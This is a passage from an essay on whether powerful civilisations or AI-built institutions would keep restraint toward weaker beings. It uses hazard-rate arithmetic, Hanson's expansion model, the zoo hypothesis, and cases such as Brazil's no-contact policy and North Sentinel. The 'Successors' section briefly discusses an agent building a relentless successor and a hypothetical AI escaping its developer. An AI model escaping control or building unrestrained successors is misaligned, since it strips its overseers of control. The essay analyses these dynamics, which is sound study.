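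In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant. A council that gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

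If the limit on helping is strict, the helpers must watch ant colonies die of something they could cure, but if it is loose, they end up choosing the ants' future for them. The inhabitants of a planet are better placed than ants if they can understand an explanation. Builders who saw a plague coming could send instructions for making a vaccine and let the inhabitants decide whether to use them. The message would still change the planet, since its inhabitants would learn that they had neighbours.

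### Whether a rule against intervention can hold

Because the builders are likely to misjudge what helps, they could adopt a rule never to step in. Suppose that on 100 occasions they think they should act, and they are right on 60. Each success prevents 10 units of harm to the inhabitants, and each mistake causes 20. If the builders act every time, they prevent 600 units of harm and cause 800, so the inhabitants would be better off under the rule.

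If each success saves 1,000 units instead, acting every time leaves the inhabitants 59,200 units better off, and the rule becomes very hard to defend. But larger rescues often risk larger mistakes. If each mistake causes 2,000 units of harm, acting every time leaves the inhabitants 20,000 units worse off, and the rule is the better choice again. To justify stepping in, the builders therefore need to know both how large the harm is and how badly their help could go wrong.

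An approaching asteroid is the clearest case for an exception. If it would certainly kill everyone, a failed rescue could hardly leave the inhabitants worse off. Their right to run their own lives is no reason to stand by, because they would die without help. The builders can also stop the asteroid and then withdraw. They don't need a council to guess what the inhabitants would want, unless they have some special reason to think the inhabitants would rather die.

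Unlike the asteroid, wars and poverty can return whenever the builders stop preventing them. To end war for good, the builders would have to control weapons, settle disputes and perhaps choose governments, and the inhabitants would lose much of what non-interference protects. The builders would still have reason to stop a war that was about to kill everyone, because disabling the weapons once would be much like deflecting the asteroid.

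An exception for great harms also gives the builders an excuse to interfere, because they decide which harms are great. John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that a people must usually win its own freedom to keep it. But he did not apply this to peoples he considered barbarous, and he defended British rule in India, which he had helped to administer for 35 years. A rule that lets the builders act only when everyone would otherwise die, and only until the danger has passed, gives them less room for such reasoning. But it also leaves the inhabitants to suffer a great deal that the builders could have prevented.

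## Whether restraint lasts

A rule against intervention protects the inhabitants only while the builders keep it. The builders could drop the rule in any century, but this doesn't make it certain that they eventually will, however long the future is. Whether they do depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that restraint ends in a given period if it has lasted until then, and on how that rate changes over time.

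If the chance that the builders drop the rule stays at 0.1 per cent a century, the chance that restraint lasts a million years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. If the chance of dropping it instead starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by a hundredth each century, the chances for all future centuries add up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Restraint then has a chance of about *e*⁻⁰·¹, or 90 per cent, of lasting forever, even though the builders could still drop the rule in any century.

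A falling rate is not always enough for restraint to last. Suppose the rate in century *n* is 1/(1,000 + *n*). It also starts at about 0.1 per cent and falls for ever, but more and more slowly. The chance that restraint survives the first *N* centuries is then 1,000/(1,000 + *N*), which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

| Hazard rate | Lasts 100,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 100 million years |
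|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every century | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 1/(1,000 + *n*) in century *n* | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% at first, then a hundredth lower each century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Whether restraint can last forever depends on the chance that it ends in each century, given that it has lasted until then. If these chances add up to infinity over all future centuries, restraint is certain to end eventually. If their sum is finite and no single century makes the end certain, restraint may last forever.

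Few weaker beings need restraint to last for ever. The Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, so restraint towards the Earth has to last only about 10 million centuries. With a constant hazard rate of about one in 100 million per century, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. That rate is 100,000 times lower than the one in the first row of the table.

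Nobody is likely to know the rate at which restraint fails, but an outsider who watched the builders for 50,000 years could learn something about it. Suppose the outsider at first thought that rates of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a century were equally likely. The probability that restraint survived all 500 centuries would be 0.7 per cent at the higher rate and 95 per cent at the lower one. If it did survive, the outsider should be more than 99 per cent confident in the lower rate.

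### Drifting aims

Aims that drift behave like the marble on a flat table. Suppose the strength of the builders' restraint is a whole number that starts at 10 and goes up or down by one with equal probability in each generation, and that they take the planet if it ever reaches 0. The drift isn't biased towards taking the planet, but the chance that they do so is 32 per cent within 100 generations and 92 per cent within 10,000. They are certain to do so eventually, because the number keeps drifting and has to reach 0 only once.

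A steady pull towards restraint makes the number less likely to ever reach 0. If the probability that the number goes up is 51 per cent, the chance that it ever reaches 0 is (49/51)¹⁰, or 67 per cent. If the probability is 60 per cent, the chance is (40/60)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Builders who taught each generation the reasons for the rule might create such a pull. Better technology could cancel it, because a planet that is easier to take requires more restraint to leave alone.

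### Successors

An agent can also end its own restraint through what it builds. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, an agent that settles for a good enough result creates a relentless successor. The danger depends on how often the agent replaces itself and how it chooses among acceptable designs. Suppose the builders of a swarm replace its governing system once a century, picking at random from designs that are good enough, and one design in a thousand is relentless. The risk at each replacement stays at 0.1 per cent, so a relentless system will almost certainly take over within a million years. It will probably stay in charge, because it has no reason to build an easygoing replacement. But if the first system ran for a century and each later one ran twice as long as the one before, there would be only 13 replacements in a million years, and the chance of avoiding a relentless system would be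 about 99 per cent.

Even if an easygoing agent never builds a relentless one, somebody else may. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI makes an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. He makes a similar point about humanity, which spread over the planet and worked out why stars burn even though many people were content to live in huts and never ask. The pressure to build relentless agents comes from competing developers who profit from ambitious systems. A civilisation with a single, contented government might not face that pressure.

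A record of restraint can also mislead. Yudkowsky points out that almost no one who seems uninterested in ruling the universe has ever had the chance to. If the builders left the planet alone for 10,000 years while they were too weak to take it, those years are weak evidence of what they will do once they can, and the hazard rate may jump when they become more powerful.

### Competition at the frontier

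Even if most agents stay restrained, those that take more may spread faster. The economist Robin Hanson models an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Settlers send out "seeds", craft that each try to found a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. Hanson assumes that colonies have different aims, or can change them, and that each chooses its own strategy. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

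Let *G* be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. If *G* were above 1 at the front, some settlers could launch their seeds a little sooner, accept that fewer would succeed, and still pull ahead without dying out, so that their descendants became the new front. At a stable front, then, *G* equals 1, because the settlers have given up all the extra colonies they could have founded in order to spread faster. If a colony there launches a million seeds, on average only one founds another colony.

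Settlers like these cannot show restraint without falling behind. Suppose that each stage of the expansion covers 10 light-years and takes 50 years. Crossing 100,000 light-years then takes 10,000 stages and 500,000 years. If one stop in a thousand has inhabitants, and sparing them adds a month each time, restrained settlers will finish only ten months behind the others, but that is enough to lose every star that goes to the first arrival.

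On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium in 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman considered how large this kind of advantage would be. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding quickly. Much depends on whether the slower Eudaimonians can keep the stars they reach. If defending a star is much easier than attacking one, they can live as they like inside their borders and lose only the stars that the Locusts reach first. But strong defences would also protect a civilisation that mistreated the weaker beings inside its borders.

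In Hanson's model, settlers leave some resources unused. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that take too long to yield a profit, and those who fall behind rush to catch up. Some inhabited planets could therefore survive in large, quiet regions, as the Earth may have done. But they would survive through neglect, and Hanson warns that slower waves of settlers might later take what the first wave left. If a second wave started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would eventually cover about half (0.79³) of the same volume.

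Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas settlers who travelled very long distances would need few. Suppose each generation of a restrained line has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing an unrestrained branch. Over 10,000 generations that each travel 10 light-years, such a branch is almost certain to appear. If each generation travelled 1,000 light-years, the settlers would cover the same distance in 100 generations, and the chance would be 9.5 per cent.

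In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argues that whether descendants plunder their surroundings or disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate with one another. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. So the settlers' behaviour at the front is what to expect if nobody can make them keep a common rule, rather than a law about powerful agents in general.

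### Locking restraint in

One way to keep a common rule is lock-in, in which a civilisation's aims or rules stay fixed for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of blog posts that this might be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument, calling his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that no in-depth technical report supported it.

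Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work people can, would make it possible to store a detailed set of values without any loss. They argue it would also make it possible to run institutions that competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors think differently. Digital minds need not die, and an institution could restore them from earlier copies if they began to change.

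Keeping several copies of a rule and correcting errors in them can greatly reduce the risk of losing it. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption each century. A single copy then has a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving a million years, as the table shows. Now suppose the builders keep three copies, compare them every century, and correct any copy that differs from the other two. If the copies fail independently, the builders lose the rule only when at least two fail in the same century. The chance of that is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is 0.001, or about 3 in a million. The rule then has a 97 per cent chance of lasting a million years. With five copies, the chance is 99.99 per cent.

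Copying a rule perfectly also preserves its flaws. A law that guaranteed the planet its sunlight but did not mention waste heat would let the builders boil its oceans. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could store the minds of the people who wrote its rules and consult them about new cases. Those people would be able to explain what they meant, but they might not have understood what the inhabitants needed.

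The argument that AGI would make lock-in feasible leaves open whether anyone will want it or manage to achieve it. A civilisation may prefer to keep learning, and an early mistake in the design could become as permanent as the rule being locked in. Lock-in also wouldn't bind civilisations from elsewhere, so a locked-in civilisation would face the same problem of competition each time it met one.

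Lock-in preserves bad treatment as well as it preserves restraint. If the builders were farming the inhabitants and had a 0.1 per cent chance each century of stopping for good, they would almost certainly stop within a million years. If they instead stored their farming policy in three copies and never questioned it, they would have a 97 per cent chance of still farming the inhabitants after a million years. The inhabitants should therefore want the builders to lock in a rule only if the rule is good, but they may have no say in the decision.

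### One agent or a hundred

Restraint becomes much harder to sustain when many agents could each end it. If 100 agents each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to a rule, the chance that they all do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that they all keep to it, each agent would need a chance of about 99.95 per cent.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the colonies are independent. A hundred colonies that run copies of the same locked-in government will mostly keep the rule together or break it together, so the chance that all keep it could be close to 95 per cent. Colonies that descend from different species, or have been out of contact for a million years, are closer to independent.

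The agents may also stop one another. If the others can block nine out of ten attempts to break the rule, each agent's chance of ending the planet's protection falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the probability that the planet stays safe is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. If they can block 99 out of 100, that probability rises to 95 per cent. But to do this, the agents must be near enough to notice a violation in time, and must think the planet is worth fighting over.

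A single dominant agent would avoid most of this difficulty. If it can stop everyone else, the inhabitants depend only on its restraint, and nobody else can gain an advantage by taking more. But if it changes its mind, the inhabitants lose all their protection at once, and nobody is left who could resist.

Agents of similar strength might get the same benefit from a binding agreement, if they could overcome the commitment problem. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests they could do so through an AI-based institution. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry out its agreed task for millions of years. Each party could inspect the design before handing over its weapons. But the parties would have little reason to include weaker beings unless at least one party insisted.

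### The zoo hypothesis

The most detailed work on restraint among many agents concerns the Fermi paradox, the mismatch between the expectation that advanced life is common in the galaxy and the lack of evidence for it. The astronomer John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that extraterrestrials might be almost everywhere but have set the Earth aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), a post on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, traces the idea back to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which intelligent races observe younger civilisations without interfering.

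Ball later distinguished keeping humanity in a zoo from ignoring it. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Ball, 1985) lists ten possible reasons why people are unaware of other civilisations. One is that these civilisations know about humanity but ignore it because it poses no threat and has nothing they want. Ball thought this explanation likely but unpopular, since people like to feel important. In the zoo scenario, they instead find people interesting and study them discreetly. They might also stay away for humanity's sake, because a civilisation that could learn everything from older ones would have nothing left to discover.

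Civilisations don't have to agree to neglect the Earth, because each can ignore it for its own reasons. But neglect lasts only if nobody with access to the Solar System ever finds a use for it, and Ball thought that humanity could take over the galaxy with unmanned probes in a few hundred thousand years. Under the zoo hypothesis, the Earth could remain undisturbed despite such expansion if other civilisations protected it, but they would all have to accept the same rule or have some way to enforce it.

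The astronomer Frank Drake objected that human history gives no support to an ethic that forbids civilisations to intervene in one another's lives. Human history is weak evidence about other species, but the defenders of such an ethic have no better evidence. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), add that if civilisations are common, all of them would have to keep the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. The stars also move relative to one another as the galaxy turns, so the Earth's nearest neighbours keep changing and a local agreement would not protect it for long.

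### Whether the first civilisation could set the rules

One civilisation might have established the rule before any others existed. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, simulated when civilisations might arise and concluded that the first could have been alone in the galaxy for up to 300 million years. It could then have guided each newcomer towards its own customs, and each newcomer could have passed them on to the next.

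The astronomer Duncan Forgan tested this "chain of culture" by adding distance to the model in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011). No influence travels faster than light. If two civilisations are 30,000 light-years apart, the earlier one can shape the later one's first steps only if it has a head start of more than 30,000 years. Forgan measures this with

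*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²,

where *t* is the time between the two arrivals, *d* is the distance and *c* is the speed of light. The chain breaks wherever *H* is negative. In his more detailed simulations, which followed the formation of stars and planets, it broke at least once in all 30 runs, even in a sparsely populated galaxy.

Forgan's estimates of how badly the chain breaks are less reliable. He reads one typical value of *H* as a head start of about 50 million years, but his formula gives roughly 150,000 years. A separate calculation still supports his main point. In one of his simpler models, 10,000 civilisations arise at random in a ring around the galaxy's centre, about 380,000 years apart on average in the busiest period. Light takes about 33,000 years to travel between two typical points in the ring. About one interval in twelve would be shorter than that, so the chain would break hundreds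 of times.

A broken link matters less if an older civilisation is still transmitting. Forgan's model in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) allows for this, and also gives each civilisation a limited lifetime. It places civilisations between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. The earliest civilisation leads a group, and a later one joins if the leader's signal could have reached it before it arose and while both existed. Civilisations outside the group form their own. A single "galactic club" could agree on a zoo, but separate "cliques" might each have their own policy.

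Most settings produced cliques rather than a single club. With an average lifetime of 100,000 years and arrival times spread over about 100 million years, each civilisation was on its own unless there were more than 300 of them. When Forgan narrowed the spread to about a million years, runs with more than a thousand civilisations produced around three groups. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single club formed only when average lifetimes exceeded about 250,000 years. Elsewhere in the paper, Forgan puts the requirement at over a million years or at several million, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

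Hair and Forgan therefore disagree about timing. Hair's argument requires a long gap after the first arrival, while Forgan's clubs form most easily when civilisations arrive close together. Forgan thinks such close arrivals are unlikely because nothing known could synchronise evolution across the galaxy. He also says that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would not be enough to create a club. That is hard to accept if the civilisation came first. Light crosses his whole region in about 65,000 years, so if the first civilisation arose a million years before the others and kept transmitting, every newcomer could have received its signals from the start. Hair's argument thus depends mainly on how long the first civilisation, or machines it leaves behind, can last.

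Receiving a message is also much easier than obeying it. Forgan's groups contain civilisations that *could* have influenced one another, which is the minimum a common rule requires. He points out that a clique's customs may change as new members join, and that a rival clique may refuse to recognise its ban. If a zoo exists, he thinks some civilisations have probably imposed it on others by political or military means.

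Enforcement of that kind could be violent. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) discusses keepers who shoot at intruders to protect the preserve. The intruders may shoot back, and if they already control many star systems, the keepers face a very large war. Keepers with a head start of millions of years might win easily, but the fighting could be hard to hide from the beings they were protecting.

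Restraint is easier for the keepers if they need to hide for only a short time. Amri Wandel has suggested that extraterrestrials may be interested mainly in technological societies, in which case they would have had to leave the Earth alone for perhaps a few thousand years or even a few hundred. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a century, one civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its restraint for 5,000 years, but a hundred independent civilisations have only a 0.7 per cent chance of all doing so. A shorter period of restraint does not explain why nobody settled the Earth during the billions of years before people existed.

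### What the silence of the sky can show

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, conclude that the best explanations of the Fermi paradox are that technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent, or that they are deliberately hiding (the zoo hypothesis). If they are right, showing that such civilisations are not extremely rare or absent would establish the zoo hypothesis. Our failure to detect any cannot show this, because we would expect the same result if they were extremely rare or absent.

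Suppose someone initially gives a probability of 30 per cent to an empty galaxy, 5 per cent to a zoo and 65 per cent to civilisations that make no effort to hide. Silence is certain in the first two cases and has, say, a 10 per cent probability in the third. After a silent search, the probabilities become 72, 12 and 16 per cent. The zoo is now more than twice as likely as it was, but an empty galaxy is still six times as likely as a zoo.

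Silence also fits explanations in which nobody is protecting the Earth. Civilisations might be hiding from one another, as in the dark forest argument, or Hanson's settlers might have rushed past long ago. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding material intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This counts against complete swarms around those stars, but we can't tell from it whether potential builders held back or never existed.

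Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think that humanity may settle the matter within about half a century if it keeps exploring. Keepers might be unable to hide their waste heat or debris from their spacecraft. Ball, however, predicted that people would never find the keepers, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015). If a thorough search had an even chance of exposing a zoo if one existed, finding nothing would double the odds against it from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. Finding nothing would leave the odds unchanged if the keepers could hide from any search.

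Even if people found evidence that keepers exist, they could infer little from it about how long the keepers' restraint will last. The outsider who watched the builders for 50,000 years could have seen them fail. People on Earth may learn much less from their own survival, because nobody would be left to record a failure if the keepers had destroyed the planet. Finding the keepers might also raise the hazard rate. If the keepers had stayed away to watch a civilisation develop without knowing about them, they would lose that reason once people found them.

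## What the human record shows

People have made rules against interfering with those they could easily override, although no one has seen an extraterrestrial civilisation spare a weaker one. Governments have forbidden contact with isolated Indigenous peoples, closed land to mining and farming, and given chimpanzees legal protection. The oldest of these rules go back about 150 years, and some have already failed.

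### Brazil's no-contact policy

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions into the forest to find isolated peoples and absorb them into the rest of society. According to Super's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, half of a people commonly died in the first year after contact, even when the expeditions brought doctors and medicines. Isolated peoples have no defences against diseases common elsewhere, so influenza can kill them. The field agent Sydney Possuelo took part in contacts with seven peoples and saw illness and death follow every time. In 1987 FUNAI, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, stopped seeking contact.

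The isolated peoples could not have forced this change. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a worldwide survey by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, the pressure came from field agents who had seen what forced contact did. Brazil also gave up the use of some land. Once FUNAI has evidence that isolated people live in an area, it can close the area to everyone except protection staff, so nobody may legally log, mine or farm there. In 1998 Brazil fully recognised a territory called Massaco for a people whom no outsider had yet seen.

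FUNAI sometimes intervenes from a distance. If a group starts approaching villages in search of tools, the agency may leave machetes and axes for it in the forest. According to Super, these tools are meant to prevent a meeting that could kill the group, whereas earlier expeditions left presents to lure people out. The tools still influence where people go, so providing them is closer to protecting the group than to leaving it alone.

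Nobody knows exactly how many groups the policy covers. Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. FUNAI has 114 records for the Brazilian Amazon and has confirmed 29 of them. In 2015 Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* put the number of societies with little or no outside contact in South America at about 50. The figures differ partly because Brazil counts each group separately even if several probably belong to one people, while Survival counts whole peoples in most other countries. Survival's estimate in 2000 was at least 70, and it attributes the rise to better information.

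### How the rule fails

In Survival International's assessment, 96 per cent of these peoples and groups face threats from businesses or criminals who want their resources. Loggers threaten nearly 65 per cent, miners more than 40 per cent and drug traffickers more than 30 per cent. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changes. This forecast comes from a campaigning organisation, and nobody can check it yet.

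The Kawahiva of Rio Pardo, who may number only a few dozen, show how slowly protection can arrive. People had reported seeing signs of them since at least the 1980s, and FUNAI confirmed their presence in 1999. The government gave their land temporary protection in 2001, but loggers and local politicians lobbied a judge, who overturned an order protecting it in 2005. The authorities reinstated the order, and the justice ministry published the territory's borders in 2016. In 2025, FUNAI was still promising to complete the process.

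A government can also evade such a rule by denying that there is anyone to protect. Survival reports that officials under President Jair Bolsonaro suppressed evidence of isolated people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could use it. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, claimed that environmentalists had invented isolated peoples to stop oil drilling. The builders of a swarm could similarly keep a promise to spare all inhabited planets and still take any planet they chose to classify as empty.

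People with little power themselves do much of the enforcement. In the Arariboia territory in north-eastern Brazil, Guajajara volunteers patrol land they share with isolated Awá. They have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they began. Loggers and others have killed six of the volunteers. Protection can work well. José Carlos Meirelles, a government protection officer, said in 2010 that the peoples his team had watched from a distance for 20 years had grown in number.

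### North Sentinel Island

India has a similar rule for North Sentinel, an island about 10 kilometres wide in the Andaman Sea. Between 50 and 150 people, known to outsiders as the Sentinelese, live there. From the 1960s, Indian officials visited with coconuts and other gifts. The islanders sometimes accepted these, but they also shot arrows at visitors who came too close. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* reports that the anthropologist Anstice Justin, who went more than 30 times, told AFP he took part in such missions until 2004. Survival says the missions ended in the late 1990s and that a public campaign helped to stop them. India now bans outsiders from the island and the surrounding five kilometres of sea, under a policy known as "eyes on, hands off".

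Some outsiders ignore the ban. The islanders killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary who landed in 2018. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, studied the tides, blew a whistle from his boat for about an hour and went ashore for a few minutes with a camera, a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. Polyakov met nobody, and a court sentenced him to 25 days in prison and a fine of 15,000 rupees. *The right not to appear* (González Senosiain, 2026) argues that social media have given the islanders' refusal of contact a value of its own, because it makes footage of them rare. An infected visitor could do enormous damage. The Great Andamanese peoples on nearby islands declined by as much as 99 per cent after outsiders reached them.

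The Indian government treats Great Nicobar very differently from North Sentinel. It plans a port, a city and a military base on Great Nicobar, where most of the Shompen people reject contact, although its own 2015 Shompen policy warned against any major port there. Boursorama's *Inde* reported in 2026 that work had begun. India has little economic use for North Sentinel and wants Great Nicobar for a port, which probably explains much of the difference. The Sentinelese are also better known and more hostile to visitors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of profit.

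### The dispute over controlled contact

The American anthropologists Walker and Hill argued in the journal *Science* that rules like these are a mistake. Their article, *Protecting isolated tribes* (2015), proposed that governments should make planned contact with isolated peoples. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* summarizes their reasoning. Walker and Hill held that isolated populations are not viable in the long run, for genetic, immunological and political reasons. Isolated peoples, they argued, stay away because they fear massacre or slavery, and would choose contact if they knew they were safe. Walker and Hill thought that well-designed contact could be "quite safe", and that governments that refused to attempt it were failing in their duty to protect these peoples.

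Survival International (2015) replied that the contacts Walker and Hill used as examples had left many people dead. Indigenous organisations also heavily criticised the editorial, according to Super. Olímpio Guajajara, one of the volunteers who patrol Arariboia, told Survival in 2016 that forced contact would be "another genocide". FUNAI has kept its policy, and said in November 2026 that the state was still not seeking contact, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026).

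In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) agreed with Walker and Hill that isolated peoples had little chance of surviving without much better protection, but he doubted that governments could be trusted with controlled contact. Peru had opened roughly a third of the reserve it created for the Yora people to gas extraction, and oil companies and loggers would welcome an official reason to go further. He wanted governments to guard the land, improve health care around it and have medical teams ready in case isolated people made contact themselves. In a second letter, the anthropologist John Bodley wrote that nobody knew whether isolated peoples or the commercial world could survive in the long run. He added that contact might simply make isolated peoples part of the world's poor.

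Feather's distrust of governments also counts against his own proposal, since the same governments would have to guard the land indefinitely. The better argument for waiting is that contact is irreversible. A government that leaves a group isolated this year can still contact it next year if the danger grows, but it cannot undo the infections that contact causes. Waiting is no longer safer if loggers are about to reach the group first.

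Walker and Hill's claim about what isolated people would choose is hard to test, because asking them already involves contact. A few cases offer some evidence. In one, three isolated Awá with much the same experience of contact made different choices. Loggers cornered two women and a teenage boy in late 2014, and the three took refuge in a village of contacted Awá. The boy settled there and married. The women received treatment for tuberculosis in the state capital, but a year later they fled back to the forest. One soon died of natural causes, and the other was found months later, weak and disoriented. She agreed to return to the village but told her relatives she was tired of outsiders handling her.

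In November 2026 a group of isolated Awá came out of the forest in Arariboia and received food. dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) reports that 15 of them met Guajajara villagers, while Survival reported that about 20 met a government team. The Awá returned to the forest afterwards. Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said the approach might be a cry for help, because loggers and miners can hem in isolated groups. FUNAI told its staff not to force contact and noted that a single approach does not mean a people has given up isolation.

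In India, Justin now argues for organised contact with the Sentinelese to protect them from intruders. His case, like much of Walker and Hill's, depends on a failure to restrain third parties. The Brazilian and Indian governments could decide to stop sending expeditions, but keeping everyone else out takes constant work. Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) warns that governments can also do harm while trying to help. Manish Chandi, a researcher who worked with the islands' peoples for decades, says misinformed welfare policies have undermined their self-sufficiency.

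### Protected land

Governments have made many more promises to leave land alone, and researchers have counted how often they break them. In *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (2019), Golden Kroner and colleagues documented legal changes to protected areas in the United States and the Amazonian countries and combined them with the available records from elsewhere. They included changes that allowed more activities in an area, shrank it, or abolished its protection.

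Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries made 3,749 legal changes that shrank protected areas or weakened their rules. The changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and weakened the rules on a further 1.66 million. Industrial development and resource extraction accounted for 62 per cent of the changes, and local people's claims to land were behind some of the others.

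Governments made 78 per cent of the recorded changes after 2000. Restraint may have weakened, but there were also far more protected areas to change by then, and recent laws are easier to find. The area removed from protection over 126 years was equivalent to about 2.6 per cent of the roughly 20 million square kilometres of land that governments were protecting in 2018.

However, much of the protected land was never in great demand. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found in *High and Far* that protected areas in 147 countries tended to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than unprotected land. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if the land became valuable. Yosemite, in California, was an early case of protected land that people wanted to use. Congress made it a national park in 1890, removed about a third of it in 1905, partly for miners and loggers,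 and in 1913 let San Francisco dam one of its valleys for water.

Governments also sometimes restore protection. In December 2017 President Trump cut the Bears Ears national monument in Utah by about 85 per cent and the neighbouring Grand Staircase-Escalante by nearly half. President Biden restored both in 2021. In 2023 about 59 per cent of voters in Ecuador chose to end oil drilling in part of the Yasuní national park, which is home to isolated peoples. The government had a year to stop, but by the deadline it had only begun to close the wells. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect two of those peoples from oil extraction and illegal logging.

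These reversals resemble the commitment problem between states, except that the government is making a promise about its own future conduct. A legislature that protects a forest cannot stop a later one from repealing the law. The animals there cannot object, so the promise lasts only if some group of people is willing and able to defend it.

### Chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have many human defenders, but their numbers are still falling. A widely repeated estimate puts the total at about 170,000 to 300,000, though surveys of the separate subspecies suggest there may be more. The best evidence of decline is for the western chimpanzee. Kühl and colleagues (2017) compared counts of sleeping nests from two different years at each of 20 sites. They estimated that the population fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, or about 6 per cent a year, and that its range shrank by 20 per cent. The much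 larger fall in numbers suggests that many chimpanzees disappeared from places still within their range, which is what hunting and disease would cause.

Protected areas cover only some of the remaining great apes. Heinicke and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 53,000 western chimpanzees remained, with a wide margin of error, and that only 17 per cent lived in national parks. Junker and colleagues (2024) compared maps of ape populations with existing and planned mines in 17 African countries and concluded that mining could affect up to 180,000 great apes, more than a third of those in Africa. Some of the demand for minerals from apes' habitat comes from cleaner technology such as electric cars. Electric car batteries also use nickel from the Indonesian island of Halmahera, where miners are digging up the forest of the isolated Hongana Manyawa.

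Even people who come to study chimpanzees can kill them by infecting them. Köndgen and colleagues (2008) found common human viruses in the tissues of chimpanzees that had died in outbreaks of respiratory disease at a research site in Côte d'Ivoire. But surveys showed that the researchers' presence had kept poachers away. As on North Sentinel, keeping a distance protects the weaker beings from disease but can leave them exposed to other outsiders.

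People have shown more restraint towards chimpanzees in laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, stopped supporting invasive experiments on them in 2015. By then many people thought such experiments were wrong, and a 2011 Institute of Medicine report had found most of them unnecessary because scientists had other methods. Changed values probably had more effect because the experiments had become much less useful. In the forests, people who want chimpanzees to survive still face demand for timber, food and ore.

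### How far the comparison goes

These records are very short compared with the periods that matter for a planet inside a swarm. Brazil's policy had lasted 39 years by 2026. If the chance of repeal were 2 per cent a year, the policy would have had a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long, but it would almost certainly be repealed within 1,000 years.

The known cases are not a fair sample either. Massacres and new mines lead to court cases and news reports, while a group that nobody disturbs leaves almost no record. Golden Kroner and colleagues set out to count reversals, so their total alone cannot give a failure rate. But some of the worst failures are also missing. The Brazilian authorities learned of the Akuntsu, a people in the western Amazon, in 1995, when gunmen hired by ranchers had left only seven of them alive. Other peoples may have died out before any outsider recorded that they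 existed.

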